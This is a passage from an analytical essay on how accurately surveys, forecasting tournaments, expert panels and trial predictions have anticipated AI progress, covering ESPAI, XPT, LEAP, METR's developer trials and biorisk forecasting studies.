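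The respondents had some idea of the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Randomly shuffling Levermore's rounded forecasts among the milestones gives a worse score, 0.27 on average. Still, the respondents were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at generating text and writing code, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors largely cancelled out in the total.

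The apparent lack of bias also depends on the question format. Alexander and Levermore used only the answers of people who were given fixed probabilities and supplied the years. The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues combines both formats, and many of its dates are later. It gives 2026 for the school essay, so the forecast that Alexander counted as exactly right is off by three years. With the combined dates, at least nine of the 11 milestones that Alexander considered reached came earlier than predicted, and only four unreached ones were overdue by mid-2023, which looks much more like underestimation of progress.

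### Why the 2022 survey changed Alexander's mind

When Alexander turned to the 2022 survey, he found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than predicted and none had arrived on time or late. Eight of the nine had arrived before the date to which respondents gave even a 10% chance. (His table for the 2016 survey marks two further milestones as reached, so consistent verdicts would give 11 early arrivals.)

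By his own dates, AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. The poker system Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, for example, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder, since people don't expect a survey about the future to ask about things that have already happened.

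ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey closed, and Alexander reports that his judges credited it with five new milestones. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years, so they had also misjudged tasks that AI had not yet done at the time of the survey. Across all the milestones, the order respondents expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

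This made Alexander doubt the 2016 result too. Respondents' dates should have stayed the same in 2022 if they had been predicting particular years and had learned nothing new, but moved six years later if they had just been choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. The median shift was three years. If a group always predicts that something will happen "in about seven years", the survey taken seven years before it happens will look accurate. The 2016 respondents may have been partly lucky in this way, though disappointments between the surveys could also have justified some of the delay.

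### Vague milestones and generous judges

How badly the 2022 respondents did depends on how strictly one reads the milestones. The milestone for simple factual questions requires AI to answer any easily searchable question better than an expert with internet access, "having found the answers on the internet". ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out, so a strict judge would have rejected it, and the respondents' prediction of 2026–27 would not yet have been wrong.

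Judges also disagree about the essay milestone, which requires an essay to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had not reached it, while Alexander judged that AI reached it that year.

Changing the verdict on a single milestone can shift the overall score. In the forum version of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore explains that he changed his mind about two milestones, StarCraft and explaining a computer's moves in a game, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The rounded forecast he used for StarCraft was 50%, which scores 0.25 whichever way he decides. The whole change therefore came from the other milestone, which requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", a standard judges could easily disagree about.

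The survey also asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system within a year if it chose to. People judging the forecasts can usually see only what somebody has built. Researchers hold an Angry Birds competition, for example, but if no leading lab cares about it, the milestone may have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. Levermore tried to allow for this by checking only forecasts that had come due at least a year earlier. He still considers his count of ten conservative, since labs may have undisclosed achievements.

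### Milestones that have not arrived

Counting only the milestones that AI has already reached can also make researchers seem to underestimate progress. Suppose researchers in 2020 give each of five milestones an even chance of arriving by 2030, and the milestones arrive in 2026, 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2034. The forecast errors average zero. But a judge who checks in 2029 will find only the first two milestones, which came four and two years early, and may conclude that the researchers underestimate progress by an average of three years. The later milestones that would balance these errors have not happened yet.

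The unreached milestones therefore have to stay in the calculation. If a milestone's predicted date has passed, the judge can record an error of at least the time since then, as the table does for Angry Birds. If the date is still ahead, the judge can use the probability forecasters gave that the milestone would arrive by the time of the check. In the example, if they had given each of the five milestones a 40% chance of arriving by 2029, they would have expected two by then. Two arrived, so the apparent bias disappears. Levermore's comparison of ten milestones with an expected nine works the same way.

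When Alexander checked the 2022 survey's predictions in 2023, he could not have found any that were too early, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024.

Some of the underestimation remains in a fairer test that counts only the milestones still open when the 2022 survey began. By Alexander's dates, there were 29. If respondents had given each a 10% chance of being met by mid-2023, they would have expected about three to be met. Six were, and respondents had given at least five of those less than a 10% chance. But ChatGPT alone met five of the six, so the result is closer to one large forecasting error than to six separate ones.

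### A bias that depends on the subject

The 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT, but their predicted dates for the 32 milestones carried over from the 2022 survey were on average only one year earlier. Grace and colleagues found that 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later. The shift seems small given how surprising ChatGPT was, although a chatbot gave little reason to expect faster progress on physical tasks such as folding laundry.

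*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that progress continued to surprise people in 2024 and 2025. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, in 2024, and its o3 scored 87.5% that December. Such examples are weaker evidence than the surveys, because a sudden jump doesn't show that experts were wrong unless they had recorded a forecast beforehand, and a list of surprising successes leaves out the tasks on which AI improved little.

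The survey results are more consistent with forecasts that were moderately accurate before 2022 and underestimated progress afterwards than with a steady bias across all milestones. But the change may be smaller than it looks. The 2016 respondents had already given dates that were too late for writing code and answering open-ended questions, but the average hid this because their dates for games and robotics were too early. Language models then improved very quickly, and most of the milestones AI reached were of the kind researchers had tended to predict too late. It is reasonable to suspect that academic forecasts about language, code and mathematics are still too late, but moving forecasts about robots earlier as well would probably make them less accurate.

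## Tournaments and panels that score probabilities

Much of the argument over the ESPAI milestones is about what they meant. Forecasting tournaments reduce such disputes because the organisers write the resolution criteria in advance. They also ask for probabilities and reward accurate forecasts. But the tournaments that cover AI are smaller and newer than the surveys, and most of their questions have not yet been resolved.

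### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score of any AI system on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks test whether a system can recognise actions in videos and objects in images altered to fool it.

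| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |
| Videos | 73% | 75% |
| Altered images | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters came within four points on both vision benchmarks but badly underestimated progress on the other two. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, notes that the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. ESPAI's respondents similarly underestimated progress in language and code, but not in other areas.

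The whole jump on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, whose developers published their results the day before the deadline. If they had published two days later, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 13% would have been slightly too high. One result on one date is therefore a poor measure of a forecaster. But the timing doesn't excuse the same forecasters' prediction of 52% for June 2025, which Minerva almost reached three years early.

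Weak incentives may explain part of the error. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for four yearly deadlines and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, whose members worked without that limit. But they also expected slower progress than occurred. Minerva's 2022 score was near the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

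Few machine-learning researchers wrote down a forecast in 2021, so it is hard to say whether they would have done better. Cotra found no advance predictions from researchers other than Steinhardt. Steinhardt had not given precise numbers, but he wrote at the time that the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprised him, and that he wasn't sure even the top end of his own range would have included 50%. He also believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. The researchers who created MATH had written that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would require better algorithms if this continued. This suggests that academics expected even less progress than the paid forecasters did, but the evidence is limited to one professor's published surprise, his impression of his colleagues and a conditional remark in a paper.

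In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own probabilities for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023, and this time he did well. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 59% chance to a higher score. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. By his own assessment, the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

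Steinhardt had listed the changes that might raise the scores, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. For MATH he identified most of the changes that mattered, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. A specialist should be better than a generalist at this kind of reasoning, though two questions are too few to show that the approach works.

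He attributed the improvement to how the forecasts were collected. His low opinion of expert forecasts in 2022 came from informal hallway conversations, whereas the forecasts he assessed in 2023 were written probabilities with small rewards for accuracy. He concluded that experts deserve more trust when they forecast under those conditions. He also acknowledged that experts who choose to register forecasts may be those most likely to be right, in which case the format itself adds less. The quick opinion a professor gives a journalist over the phone is closer to the hallway conversations than to the written forecasts.

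### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

XPT had a larger set of questions, answered by superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 2023). Sources differ on how many of the 169 participants belonged to each group. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. From June to October 2022, participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

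The debate seems to have helped on some questions. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had just reached 50%, and Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have given higher forecasts simply because they had heard about that result in time. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal.

On other questions the debate may have spread a mistake. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Lukas Finnveden points out in a comment under Cotra's post that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion. Cotra thought the final figures were far too low, and expected a single run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

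The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One of the four was about QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts.

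| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute's summary does not separate university researchers from other AI specialists, so the expert column is only indirect evidence about academics.

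For the three benchmarks, the percentages presumably mean the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. All four outcomes were therefore higher than either group thought most likely. If the questions were independent, this would happen to well-calibrated forecasters one time in 16, so it is only mild evidence that the experts were biased. The evidence of bias is stronger for the superforecasters, because every outcome was in roughly the top fifth of what they expected, which would happen to well-calibrated forecasters about one time in 600. The same improvements in language models raised all of the scores, so the true odds are less extreme for both groups.

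The 21.4% figure for MATH may overstate the probability the experts gave to the actual result. According to Steinhardt, their final median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. A Metaculus question on the same benchmark, Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, resolved at 94.8%. Those numbers imply that the experts gave a score that high only about a 5% chance. The institute may have used stricter rules about which results count, or combined the individual forecasts differently.

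The Olympiad question has a yes-or-no answer, so it is easy to compute Brier scores from the two groups' probabilities:

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Both scores are very poor. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts gave the event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their Brier scores differ fairly little because both groups were so far from 100%. If AI had failed to win gold, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005, so the superforecasters' greater confidence would have gained them very little.

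### Near-equal accuracy over 38 questions

Across all the settled questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Overall parity does not contradict the AI results. On a simple average of Brier scores over 38 questions, the experts' 0.12 lead on the Olympiad question would put them ahead by only about 0.003 (0.12 ÷ 38). Most of the other questions were about subjects such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. Overall parity is therefore weak evidence about which group to consult on AI. The experts did better on all four AI questions, though four related questions are also a small sample.

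The climate questions suggest that the experts' lead on AI may come from optimism about their own field. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. If people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, AI experts could beat generalists during a boom without understanding its causes.

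Individual participants in both groups failed to beat either of the simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and "nothing changes" is a very good forecast for both. For MATH, "nothing changes" gave a bad forecast of 50% for 2024, and the experts' median of 80% was far closer to the result on Metaculus. A straight line through the scores of early 2021 and mid-2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2024. Participants therefore failed to beat the simple rules in the tournament as a whole, but this may not hold for AI benchmarks.

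The clearest practical result is that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, this is like moving from the middle of the group to better than 84% of its members. The medians also showed weak signs of beating a forecast of "nothing changes", but they did not beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the group's 3rd percentile. A government could probably get a much more accurate forecast by asking twenty professors and taking the median than by asking one. The median would still carry any bias the professors share, as the medians on AI and climate technology show.

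The organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. But they found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. More XPT questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

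### How LEAP recruits and pays its panel

XPT was a single event, but in LEAP the same institute asks one panel new questions roughly every month and repeats some of them later. To find computer scientists, the organisers listed highly cited AI researchers of different ages and people who had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. They found economists through citations, a standing panel of prominent economists and attendance lists from AI conferences. They also invited researchers at policy institutes and industry staff who had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies.

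Murphy and colleagues report how many people on each list completed at least one survey. They count each person under the category in which the organisers first found them, so the counts differ from the panel's final membership, which also reflects referrals and job changes.

| Group | People on the full list | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
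| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

About one in twelve of the listed computer scientists took part, a lower rate than in any ESPAI round with a published figure. LEAP is a much larger commitment, with five or six questions a month for at least three years. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes for half the pay. These differences could be one reason for any gap in accuracy between the two groups.

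### Similar forecasts and equal accuracy

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The LEAP team made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, and 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. Experts disagreed a great deal, but their profession explained little of the disagreement.

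The tests can't establish that different kinds of experts make identical forecasts, so one kind may still be more accurate than another. On LEAP's question about AI use at work in 2030, for instance, the median was 18% and the middle half of the answers ran from 9% to 30%. With answers that spread out and about 70 people per group, a rough calculation suggests that two groups would have to differ by about five percentage points, over a quarter of the median, for a test to reliably find a significant difference.

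Groups with the same median forecast can also contain forecasters of very different accuracy. Suppose five economists predict that a benchmark score will be 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, while five computer scientists predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Neither group tends to give higher forecasts than the other. If the score turns out to be 50%, the economists miss by 1.2 points on average and the computer scientists by 24, so someone consulting only one person would have a strong reason to choose an economist.

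LEAP's design may bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The survey supplies background information and, where available, past values of the quantity being forecast, so an economist who has never heard of a benchmark still sees its recent scores before answering. This is sensible if the aim is to collect thoughtful forecasts, but the results do not show what the same economist would tell a journalist without that help.

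The groups may also look alike because similar people joined from each. A computer scientist who agrees to make forecasts every month may have more in common with an economist who does the same than with colleagues who declined. Reweighting the answers will not remove a similarity in temperament. The agreement within LEAP is weaker evidence about the professions than about the people who joined. Karger and colleagues' separate survey offers another way to compare economists with people from AI companies.

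Only scoring their forecasts can show whether the groups are equally accurate. The institute has said it will use LEAP to identify the most accurate forecasters, but its published results through the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, compare the groups' forecasts, not their accuracy.

### LEAP's early results

A few of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with results. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, participants predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) gives median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute concluded that the median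 expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The jump was smaller than it looks in percentages. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the total solved by AI systems by two. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. But even the bottom of that range is above the panel's median for 2026. The question will also settle at 33% or higher whatever the reason for the result, because it is settled by the best score.

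In the eighth wave, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach on software tasks by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, which was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the median expert's year-end forecast.

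It is too early to count this as a miss. The best horizon so far was 18 minutes below the experts' median, and new models tend to arrive irregularly, so a large jump in May does not mean there will be another by December. But the record can only rise, and a fairly small increase would put it above all three medians. On a longer-term question in the same wave, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, which reverses the pattern from XPT. The median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

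The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 75% by 2030 on Tiers 1–3, the less difficult problems. The median member of the public predicted 50%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. That was already more than half of the experts' figure for 2030, but it doesn't by itself show that they underestimated progress, since the remaining problems may be harder.

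Epoch AI's article covers a separate contest with 421 forecasters, most of whom came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They were mostly junior and tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. This does not show that they were better forecasters than LEAP's experts, because they forecast only to the end of the year, while LEAP's experts forecast more than five years ahead.

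The results on LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon both suggest that LEAP's experts underestimate AI progress, but these two questions are not a random sample of LEAP's. As with the ESPAI milestones, underestimates show up first, because a forecast of too much progress by 2030 cannot be proven wrong until then. Both results also concern software, where expert forecasts had already tended to be too late. LEAP also asks about robotaxis, drug sales and electricity use, and these results do not show that its experts are underestimating those.

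### The 2050 date for artificial general intelligence

In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it is conditional on the panellists reaching agreement. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

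The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. Including it, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The chance reaches 50% when the conditional figure reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is in the late 2050s. The estimate is approximate because it treats the group's medians as one person's forecasts.

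The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that surpassed most office workers but not the best lawyers would not qualify.

However, LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet in one respect than HLMI, which also covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's experts still gave a later date for AGI than the 2042 that ESPAI's respondents had given for HLMI more than a year earlier, at the end of 2024. Different samples and wording could explain the gap, but it is another reason not to put much confidence in either date.

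LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it measures changes of opinion better than ESPAI, where an earlier forecast date can partly reflect a different set of respondents. In LEAP's first and eighth waves, participants predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among participants who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals changed their minds, though 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

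### Criticism of the three scenarios

LEAP's most disputed question presented participants with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI can produce a song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major record label. None of the scenarios had progress more or less stopping. The critic argued that this could anchor participants, making rapid change seem normal and a standstill seem too unlikely to consider.

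A member of the LEAP team replied in the comments that the question asked which scenario best matched reality, so someone who expected stagnation could choose "slow". The team had wanted a short question, and other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes. Some participants had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

This reply covers how a sceptic should answer but not anchoring, because people can understand the instructions and still be influenced by the examples. The critic cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. The LEAP team member attributed this to the special difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. That seems right for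 a difference of that size, but ESPAI's gap between tasks and occupations shows that wording can also matter a lot for ordinary probabilities. Measuring the effect here would require giving some participants a different set of scenarios. The team member said that LEAP was testing for such effects and would publish more about them.

The critic also objected to presenting predicted vote shares as probabilities, a problem titotal later explained in detail. The institute conceded this point, and by 2 December 2025 it had replaced the average expert's "23% chance" of rapid progress with a prediction that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario in 2030.

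Even after the correction, this question shares a limitation with the AGI question. The panel's own future opinion will settle both, so participants score well by predicting what their fellow panellists will say. If the panel is slow to recognise an advance, a forecaster who expects the delay will score better than one who correctly predicts the advance itself.

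## Predicting the results of AI experiments

Experts can also predict an experiment's result before anyone has seen it. The design fixes the participants, tasks and measure of success in advance, so the result leaves less room for dispute than ESPAI's milestones do, and no panel has to vote on what happened. But an experiment usually produces only one main result, however many experts predict it.

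### A trial of AI tools for programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects that they had already worked on for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, they could not seem more productive with AI by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

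METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The economists were mainly academics and PhD students from leading universities, while the machine-learning group included both academics and frontier-lab staff. Both groups received detailed information about the study design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

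| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' prediction | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is quite uncertain. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a large speed-up in this setting. A forecast of no effect would have been off by 19 percentage points, compared with 58 for the economists, 57 for the machine-learning experts and 43 for the developers.

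The experts had a small incentive to be accurate. METR offered most of them up to $50 and about a third up to $100, with smaller payments for larger errors. On the $50 scale, an expert who predicted a 39% time saving would have earned about $18, and one who predicted no effect would have earned almost $49.

The experts' predictions were fairly reasonable given earlier research. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI sped up coding tasks by 21% and 56%, and the experts' averages fall almost exactly midway between those figures. But such experiments used artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. The developers in METR's study worked on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, knew much about the code that nobody had written down, and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The experts seem to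 have underestimated how much this setting would matter, even though METR had described it to them.

Using the tools hardly changed the developers' belief that AI saved them time. But they had some idea of where it would help, since AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they had predicted the largest savings. ESPAI's 2016 respondents, by contrast, were fairly accurate about how many milestones AI would reach, but not about which ones.

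Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well help more. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. These limits weaken the trial as evidence that experts overrate AI's usefulness in general, but they don't excuse the experts' forecasts, which were of the trial's own estimate.

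### What the follow-up changes

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the returning developers' time by an estimated 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by an estimated 4% (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR calls these results an unreliable signal and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

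Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI would halve the time on three and make no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI would save three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Asking people directly does not easily solve this problem. METR (2026), which ran a survey in May about AI's effects on speed and value, called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considered them flawed partly because respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions. The developers in the first trial, for example, thought they had been faster when they had been slower.

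The experts' predictions were about the tools of early 2025, so the follow-up does not make them correct. But METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current tools. The experts may have predicted a benefit that arrived later than they expected. The data cannot show whether they did. A 38% time saving is at the far end of the interval for returning developers and outside the interval for new recruits, but the missing tasks may be the ones where AI saved the most time.

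### The virology test

In biology, experts made the opposite error about a test score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology labs and think tank researchers, so the sample was only partly academic. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

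One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. Within months, the institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI with the virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team as of April 2025. Most participants were thus wrong by more than five years.

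The institute uses both "match" and "outperform" in its summary, which matters if o3 only matched the best team. But Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, separately tested 27 models and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the test's text-only questions. Justen did not compare o3 with the best team, but the result makes it less likely that the institute's finding was a fluke.

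Some of the error may have come from misjudging the virologists. The institute made its comparison with them after collecting the forecasts, so participants may not have known what score AI had to beat. Anyone who expected the virologists to score higher than they did would have given too late a date, even with a perfect forecast of AI's score.

The virology test was also only one of the study's 13 capabilities. The institute reported that AI had probably reached one other, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Participants expected AI to reach most of these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, so, as with LEAP, the results so far can reveal only underestimates of progress.

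The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. That fivefold increase makes sense only if a high score indicates that AI can help people do dangerous things in practice.

### A trial in the laboratory

Soon afterwards, a trial measured some of that practical help (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had the internet but no language models. The other half also had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters turned off. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

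In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict that share. They collected the predictions after the trial had begun but before the results were in. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
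| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. Differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at this kind of prediction.

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the results, mostly because they greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed. Knowing how to do laboratory work may make it harder to imagine how a beginner will fail at it. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by ten percentage points, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply a rise of eight points, from 8% to 16%. The virologists therefore expected a smaller relative benefit, an increase of a third rather than a doubling.

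The trial clearly shows that forecasters expected too many people to succeed with AI. Their median forecast was 27%, but only four of 77 people succeeded, which by a rough calculation is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The evidence that they overestimated the relative benefit of AI is much weaker, because with only nine successes in total, even a doubling of the success rate is hard to rule out. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply a ratio of about 2.3, which is within that range.

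AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. So a forecaster who expected some benefit may have been right, even though the main measure did not show one.

### Why test scores and practical benefits might differ

Experts underestimated AI on the virology test, as they did on several benchmarks in XPT and LEAP, but overestimated its measured benefit in both trials. One possible reason is that they underestimate both how fast AI's answers improve and how much work people still have to do to benefit from them. A test gives an AI system a self-contained question and grades the answer. For the same system to be useful, someone has to ask it the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and do the rest of the work.

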